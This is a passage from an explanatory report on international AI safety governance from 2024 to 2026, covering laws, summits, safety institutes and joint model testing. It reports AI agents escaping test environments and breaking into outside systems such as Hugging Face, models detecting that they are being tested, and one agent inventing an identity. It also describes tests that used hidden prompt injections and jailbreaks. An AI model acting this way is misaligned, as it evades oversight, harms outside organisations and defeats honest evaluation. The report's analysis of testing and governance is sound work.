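California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and is closer to the Seoul text. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it defines its thresholds. Because compliance is required, a company that breaks its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

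New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, improves on California's law mainly by requiring faster reporting. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The EU code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. These duties go well beyond the Seoul pledge, in which companies agreed only "to work toward information sharing". They also fill a gap, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

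California punishes companies for breaking their own rules but does not set the thresholds, so a company can lower its standards, publish the new version and comply with that. The threat of a fine even gives it a reason to write vaguer promises. The EU's approach seems better because its code sets some minimum content, though it too leaves most of the numbers to the companies.

### Are voluntary pledges empty?

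The Seoul pledges seem to have led more companies to publish detailed safety policies, contrary to critics who call such pledges empty. Three signatories had a detailed policy before Seoul, and twelve had one by the end of 2025. Some of the nine that added one might have done so anyway, but a deadline set in front of governments probably had some effect on companies such as Naver and G42, which were under less public pressure than OpenAI. The policies also made later laws easier to write, because lawmakers could require something that leading companies were already doing.

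The benefits were uneven, however. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found a similar divide in how companies kept an earlier set of promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum each scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Pledges appear to work best on companies that already care about their reputation for safety, but people worry more about other companies.

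The critics are closer to the truth on restraint. Companies do sometimes hold a model back, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it restricted access to Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, before publicly releasing a successor with more safeguards. But a company that can rewrite its promise to pause when the promise becomes burdensome has not given other companies or governments much to rely on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable replacement in place. This slightly understates the progress made by the EU and California, whose laws have made it harder for companies to ignore their own frameworks. However, those laws do not cover a Chinese developer that serves only the Chinese market, whereas the Seoul pledge, for all its faults,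 was signed by both American and Chinese companies.

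## What became of the summit process after Seoul?

The ministers' proposals on thresholds for severe risk were due at the Paris summit of February 2025, but by then the hosts had moved on to other subjects and the proposals never appeared. Safety became a main subject of international meetings again only in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their developers' tests and broken into real computer systems. Those who have made appeals since then ask for more than anyone did at Bletchley, but the American government opposes the kind of institution they propose.

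### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and made safety one of five topics. About 60 signatories, including China, India and France, backed a closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They wanted wider access to the technology, lower energy use and better outcomes for workers. They listed safety among the qualities AI should have, but had no plan for catastrophic harm.

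The United States refused to sign. The Trump administration was three weeks old, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

The United Kingdom also refused to sign, for nearly the opposite reason. Its government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. This stated objection fits what Britain had been working for since Bletchley, though some critics suspected that the government mainly wanted to stay close to Washington, and that may have played a part.

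Improve the News, a site that sets out rival readings of the same story, gives the case for the French agenda, which is that environmental damage, exclusion and unreliable information are problems now, while superintelligence is a far-fetched fear. The campaign petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". Tegmark's remark goes a bit too far, since the scientific report that governments had requested at Bletchley came out in time for Paris. But the French approach did have a drawback, since no later summit took up the missing thresholds.

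### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's remit became narrower but still covered the dangers that had most worried governments at Bletchley.

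The American institute changed more. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, but added the job of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules, including those of other members of the international network the institute had helped to found.

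Both institutes kept testing models under their new names. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute made new agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new names therefore reflect what the two governments wanted to be seen doing more than what their scientists did.

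### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, which was the first in a developing country. The Indian government organised it around three "sutras" and seven "chakras" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The sutras were people, planet and progress. The chakras were themes, each with its own working group, and one dealt with safety and reliability, according to Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit*.

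Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, signed the closing declaration. They agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the basis for public trust and for social and economic benefits. Hardly any government could object to that, which probably explains why so many signed. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that analysts had expected little, given the summit's broad focus and the vague promises made at the first three summits.

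The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and was glad there were any at all, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). His assessment seems about right. By signing, the Trump administration showed that it would still join a text that imposed no obligations on it. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

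### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society, whereas Britain had chosen whom to invite to Bletchley. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

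The aims are broader too. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four themes, alongside the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human oversight. Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Most governments at the UN have hardly any AI of their own, so they will naturally ask for access before they ask for restraint.

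The UN's 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, provides the evidence for the dialogue. The panel's first report, like Bengio's earlier one, recommends no policies, because the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting at which experts were fairly positive about the dialogue's Geneva session, though some found the discussion abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term.

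### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organisation in July 2025, but no country formally announced that it would join until a year later (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Twelve are Asian and ten are African, and the others include Russia, Brazil and Cuba (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

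Bletchley produced a declaration and a plan to meet again. The Shanghai agreement has a stronger legal form because it creates the World AI Cooperation Organization, a permanent intergovernmental body with a headquarters, which countries join by treaty. The organisation's stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Chinese officials have mostly promoted it as a way for developing countries to build their own AI, and its known aims include no limit on what a developer may build.

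Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues heard from dismissed the organisation as mostly "optics", with no Western members and few African ones. It does lack Western members, so it includes only one of the two main developers. But its 10 African signatories seem to contradict the claim that it has few African members.

The United States has been building its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It is meant to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, not to test AI for safety, and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. At its second summit, 35 countries including the United States signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Some of the experts worried that the two groups would push other countries to choose a side, although Kazakhstan has joined both.

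### The incidents of summer 2026

Between May and September 2026, companies disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents had acted outside the limits of a test. In the most serious cases, the agents left the closed test environment and broke into outside organisations' systems. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists cases involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot.

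Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets. At Bletchley, governments had described "unintended issues of control" as a future possibility, and diplomats now had examples from both the United States and China. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel warned on 21 September that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

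### The Call for Control

The same day, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories want three things:

1. Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
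2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The third demand revives the idea that ministers had dropped after Seoul. They had never said what should happen when a model became too dangerous, and the Call at least provides for a meeting. But it does not specify the thresholds, and the word "explore" does not commit anyone to creating anything.

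Twenty countries and the president of the European Commission backed the Call at its launch. Besides Finland and Norway, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Half of the 20 had not signed at Bletchley. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France did not back the Call at its launch. By 20 November, 32 countries had backed it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

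Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed such appeals but thought them far too weak. He wants every country to license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Governments could do all of this without waiting for an international institution, although a small country would struggle to do so alone.

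### The Security Council and the American refusal

France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September to discuss AI and international security. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers were Bengio and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July.

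Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their requests. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Delangue, wary of frightening the public, asked that companies be required to share complete records of their agents' actions. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Despite their many disagreements, all four wanted better incident reporting, which suggests that this is one of the easier things to agree on.

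Bengio told the ambassadors that the companies can slow down, rejecting their argument that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said.

The day before, President Trump had used the General Assembly to reject any international scheme to govern AI. At the Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026). He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques that force countries to take sides and urged countries to promote open-source models. He did not reject international rules in the way Trump and Kratsios had.

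The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, which no AI summit can do. But the United States and China each hold a veto, so American opposition alone can block a resolution that creates a new regulator. The two governments preferred to deal with each other directly, and announced their own AI dialogue later that week.

### Bridgetown, November 2026

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Earlier that month, France had secured support for a Paris Declaration on AI safety from a smaller group of governments and companies.

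Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk. The framework would include shared safety measures, similar approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this alone. According to Global Issues, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as something countries could use to build up their own safety systems, rather than a treaty or regulation. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wants it ready within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to take it forward.

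The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of shared AI chips. The organisers had ruled out a negotiated text and any discussion of military AI.

This request for money is connected to safety. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. If an AI agent attacks a bank in a country without such a team, there may be nobody to stop it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted a developer to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said that this "has to be a condition of the sale".

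### Who signed, and what is lost without the main developers

| Text | Who backed it | United States? | China? | Main content on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at first | Yes | Yes | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; study the risks together |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Identify thresholds for severe risk |
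| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories; not the United Kingdom | No | Yes | Safety as one of several desirable qualities |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries | Yes | Yes | Secure, trustworthy and robust AI as a general aim |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries, later 38 | No | Yes | "Beneficial, safe and fair" AI as a general aim |
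| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the Commission president, later 32 countries | No | No | Mandatory testing; explore an institution with powers of verification |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Issued by the summit, without signatures | Not applicable | Not applicable | Invest in countries' capacity to use and test AI |

Only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations have the support of both the United States and China, and neither requires a government to do anything. The Call for Control contains the most specific demands, and neither country has signed it, which is probably not a coincidence. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders could not have proposed a new institution in a text that had to satisfy Kratsios, so going ahead without the United States let them set a clearer goal.

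The Call's signatories lost direct influence over the models. The UN panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. American officials can also test many of the leading models before release under their agreements with companies. The signatories largely depend on what those officials or the companies choose to share.

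Signatories have some power as customers. In a video message to Bridgetown, President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of France's own appeal before entering a market. The EU's AI Act already works in roughly this way, and few companies would want to lose Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia together. But countries also depend on American models, and the fear of losing access weakens their position when setting conditions. After the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access, Tanner and colleagues report.

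Market rules that applied only at the point of sale would also have come too late to prevent the summer's worst incidents, which happened while developers were testing their models. OpenAI had not yet released the models that broke into Hugging Face. To prevent such incidents, buyers would have to set conditions on how companies develop and test models at home, which is much harder to check without the home government's help.

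### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a Manchester Compact under British leadership in 2027, which is meant to bring the United States and China back into one agreement. The G20 is much smaller than the UN but includes the countries that matter most for frontier AI. Its members include the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union.

Burnham's immediate worry was that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which the Prime Minister's Office called a "dangerous tipping point". The AI Security Institute was more careful in its letter to the prime minister, which Burnham read to a parliamentary committee. The institute wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models and that this appears to speed up development, but that it is "highly uncertain" how far the process will go (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI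 debate with Andy Burnham*).

Kratsios objected most plainly to a new international institution, and none of the compact's four guardrails requires one. The Trump administration might also accept the guardrail on independent checks if the American institute could carry them out. The single set of global standards that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, described to the Security Council may be harder for the administration to accept, since it has told the institute to resist foreign rules it considers burdensome.

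G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, but when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, most of the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could also go ahead without the United States in 2027, but the resulting compact would have much the same weakness as the Call for Control.

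## What safety research do governments already do together?

Nine countries and the EU test AI models together through the Network, and about 30 governments advise on a common scientific report. China helps with the report, although it is not a Network member. The United States, which is a member, nominated nobody to advise on the latest edition. So far, governments have learned more from the joint tests about how to test models than about how dangerous any model is.

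### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had backed the Seoul annex on safety science, as had Germany and Italy, which have no seats of their own in the Network. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out plans to work on research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Members would share results from their national evaluations only "as appropriate", so each could keep its findings to itself.

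Members dropped "safety" from the Network's name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became coordinator there, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name is arguably more accurate, because the members' joint work had been about measurement from the start.

Since then, they have mainly produced written guidance. The eight points they agreed in February 2026 are fairly basic. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the results are. Members left open how much to publish when a test reveals a dangerous ability. The Canadian institute has since argued for publishing as much as possible while holding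 back sensitive material, such as data sets on chemical weapons or hacking.

The first full guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came out in July 2026. It covers tests that software can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. Evaluators should always mark different models' answers the same way, but may need to ask the questions differently, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's abilities.

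The guide leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of what a model tends to do, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Ministers at Seoul would have needed these tests for their severe-risk thresholds. Starting with the easier tests is reasonable, and UK AISI promises more guidance, particularly on agents, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

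### China's counterpart

The Network's founders left China out (DigiChina, *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, 2025). Three months later, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's version of a safety institute.

It is quite different from the British or American institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not test models itself. It is a coalition of eight existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The founders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. In autumn 2025 the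 association still had no budget or dedicated staff of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

Some of its members do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks and test results for Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangers that Chinese testers had mostly neglected, such as strategic deception and help with weapons.

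The association's founding document also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic risks, which is close to what ministers promised at Seoul. In July 2026 the association held a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluation and standards, a much more limited form of cooperation than joint testing. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists members of British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations among the more than 70 participants.

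### The joint tests

The Network has run three joint exercises. It does not seem to have published a fourth since July 2025.

| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Llama 3.1 405B | English for two tests; 14 languages for the third |
| Safeguards across languages, February 2025 | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu |
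| Agents, July 2025 | The same nine | Two agents tested for fraud and leaks, two for hacking; names withheld | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu for fraud and leaks |

The United States took part only in the pilot, although the testers in 2025 used the American institute's version of one hacking benchmark. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models.)

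#### The pilot: one test, different scores

The three institutes in the pilot chose to test a model Meta had already released on public benchmarks that were mostly too easy to reveal anything new about it. They wanted to find out whether they could run the same test and get the same results, and at first they could not.

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. But Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams' first results differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore's score was 89.9%.

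The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on answer length, which can cut a model off before it reaches the final number. The other was the software that extracts the final number from the text, which can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected form. After the teams fixed these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

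A six-point difference hardly matters on a school maths test, but it would matter if two governments had agreed to require safeguards for any model that scored above 93% on a test of dangerous knowledge. With the first set of results, one government would have acted and the other would not, and each might have suspected the other of protecting a company.

On the second benchmark, which tests reading comprehension, the teams' scores differed in a way that debugging could not fix. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the American team, which asked it to reason first and spent extra time improving its instructions. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in the United Kingdom. None of these scores is wrong. The American score is probably closer to what a determined user could get out of the model, and the British score to what a casual user would get. Laboratories have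 to agree on which of these to measure before they can compare their results.

The American team alone ran the third benchmark, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages, so the next exercise brought in native speakers.

#### Safeguards in ten languages

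Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The teams used almost 700 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They translated the prompts into nine other languages, though not every prompt into every language.

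Singapore used its own testing software for every language to keep the method the same. A third AI model marked the replies, and human annotators at the participating institutes marked them again using a common guide. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found, on average, 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but does not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Jailbreaks were the biggest problem, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

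The AI marker was unreliable. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Its most common mistake was accepting replies that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man, the model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would need. The AI marker passed this reply, though the human marker did not.

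Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Most languages had few human graders, and the scores came from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

#### Agents

The Network published the third exercise when it met in Vancouver in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on hacking.

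In the tests for fraud and leaks, each agent received 156 tasks per language and simulated tools for jobs such as reading files. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was vague or carried a risk the user had not noticed, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one containing a password.

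In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the two agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. The pass rate reflects both safety and competence, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use the tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. Low scores therefore do not show how often the agents would do real harm.

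Both agents seemed harder to hijack in Farsi than in English when the user's own request was innocent. The Canadian team concluded that this was probably only because the agents were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The testers also made mistakes. They sometimes translated a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. A few agents noticed that the set-up was artificial. One invented an identity for a social security application and added that such simulations should be used responsibly. This time the testers used two AI systems to mark the results, and these disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

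The British, Australian and EU teams tested two open models' hacking skills on puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each puzzle, changing one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. In one set of runs, the models succeeded in roughly 57% and 68% of attempts on the easier benchmark, but only about 8% and 11% on the harder one. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Doubling the amount of text the agents could use made almost no difference, because they had usually stopped making progress well before the limit.

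The puzzles had faults. The instructions for one referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", which ruined four of the ten attempts. Signs of a fault in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so the scores may understate what the models could do. The write-up also contains an error. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the testers made its output more random, but the list of lessons attributes this to Model F.

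### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* under Yoshua Bengio. The British government commissioned it, and its secretariat is in the UK institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person to an advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback, but Bengio and his colleagues had full discretion over the content. Governments have much more control over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

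Under this arrangement, no government can delete an awkward finding, but governments can more easily ignore a report they never had to approve. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a critical newsletter from Equitable Futures. The advisory panel has no American member, which is consistent with that account.

The 2026 edition reports broad agreement among its writers about the current state of AI. AI has improved quickly, especially in mathematics and programming, but unevenly. Safeguards are improving, though skilled attackers can still get round them. Testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often detect that they are being tested.

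Experts disagree mainly about the future. Some expect AI progress to slow by 2030 and others expect it to speed up, and economists differ on whether new jobs will make up for those that AI replaces. The sharpest disagreement is over the risk of losing control of AI. The report sets out the rival views without trying to settle them. This is probably right where the evidence is thin, but it gives a minister little help in deciding how much to spend on the problem.

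### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does a similar job for a larger group of governments. The General Assembly appointed its members, who serve as individuals, in February 2026 over American objections. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so it is reasonable to ask why both are needed.

The UN panel has a broader subject, covering the opportunities and social effects of AI as well as the risks. It also answers to every UN member, so a government that had no part in Bletchley may trust its version more. The older report can go deeper into the technical evidence on dangerous abilities, and it is two full editions ahead. If the two reports reached different conclusions, each government could quote the one it preferred, but having the same person in both roles makes such a split less likely.

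### The Singapore Consensus

Both reports assess what scientists know. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* of May 2025 lists what they should try to find out, under three headings:

- **Assessment:** how to measure dangerous abilities, forecast risks and audit models reliably.
- **Development:** how to specify what a system should do, build it to do that, and check that it does.
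- **Control:** how to monitor a system once it is in use, and how to step in or shut it down when something goes wrong.

Each line of work is meant to catch some of what the others miss. If a model passes its tests but still misbehaves, for example, monitoring would ideally detect the misbehavior.

The document came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which had more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, academics from American and Chinese universities, and staff of several safety institutes. Xue Lan, a leader of CnAISDA, helped write it. But the participants took part as experts, and no government signed the document or promised to pay for the research.

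### What has this work changed?

The clearest gain from this joint work is better testing. After the pilot, the institutes knew to compare settings before comparing scores. After the second exercise, they used two AI markers instead of one and kept the AI verdicts off the human markers' sheets so that people would not copy them. These improvements are small, but many published scores still lack such checks.

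Governments have also begun to share a vocabulary. The Chinese-led World Internet Conference group cites the *International AI Safety Report*, the UN panel and the Singapore Consensus in its study of frontier risks. Shared terms help negotiators debate a risk without first arguing over definitions.

There is no sign that the joint work has changed any decision to release a model. The pilot and the second exercise could hardly have done so, because all three models tested were already public. Governments do the more consequential testing separately. The American institute has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards for testing, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

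### Is this only cooperation among friends?

Critics can fairly object that the Network brings together governments that already trust each other. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American institute wants the Network to support practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", which suggests that China is unlikely to be invited.

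The objection is right about the membership, but cooperation among friends is harder than it suggests. Three friendly institutes needed weekly meetings and each other's code to agree on a score on a school maths test. Rivals would face the same technical problems with much less goodwill, so it makes sense for friends to solve them first.

Some of the results reach China anyway, because the Network publishes its methods. The Shanghai laboratory ran its 2025 risk tests on Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software. Closer collaboration is riskier, especially for Americans. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and transfers of technology. The listing does not forbid scientists to talk to each other, but its limits are unclear enough to discourage them. Joint research between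 rivals therefore depends a lot on the topic, because some safety work reveals much less than other work.

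## Which safety research could rival states share?

Rivals can probably share procedures, such as a common way to report AI accidents, and research into checking each other's claims without giving away much of value. Joint tests for dangerous abilities are harder, because a test can contain secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) ranks these areas in roughly this order, based on what each might give away.

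Governments can cooperate on safety research in two ways. They can coordinate, which means agreeing on a goal and pursuing it separately, as ministers did at Seoul. They can also collaborate by doing the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested an OpenAI model. Coordination usually requires less trust.

### Four risks of working with a rival

1. **Advancing the global frontier.** Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
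2. **Differentially advancing a rival's capabilities.** The rival may gain more from the work than the country that is ahead.
3. **Exposing other sensitive information.** To estimate what an AI cyberattack could do to a power grid, for example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of the grid.
4. **Providing opportunities for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software, or misuse shared resources.

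A country that believes it is ahead has the most reason to fear helping its rival catch up. It may also dislike a gain that benefits everyone equally, if it wanted that gain only for itself.

### Four areas of research

Verification research develops ways to check existing claims, such as a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular data set, rather than to investigate what data it used. Proving how much compute went into a model doesn't improve the model, and the parties can agree beforehand on what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Cooperation is riskier when the work involves chip designs, or inspectors who might learn how a data centre protects itself. A partner could also build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools.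 Developing the tools in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make that harder.

Protocols are written procedures and statements of good practice. They include safety frameworks, definitions of an AI incident, standards for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reviews of the evidence, such as Bengio's report. The risks are low because the parties are mostly writing down what they both know. Politics is a bigger problem, since states and companies often use standards to favour themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Chinese actors who promoted telecommunications standards that suited them and then enforced these on foreign companies in China, but the researchers consider such abuse exceptional.

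Infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that researchers use, is risky to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a harmful model, though sharing one would make it easier for each side to notice what the other was doing. Testing software is much safer to share, and the Shanghai laboratory already uses the British institute's.

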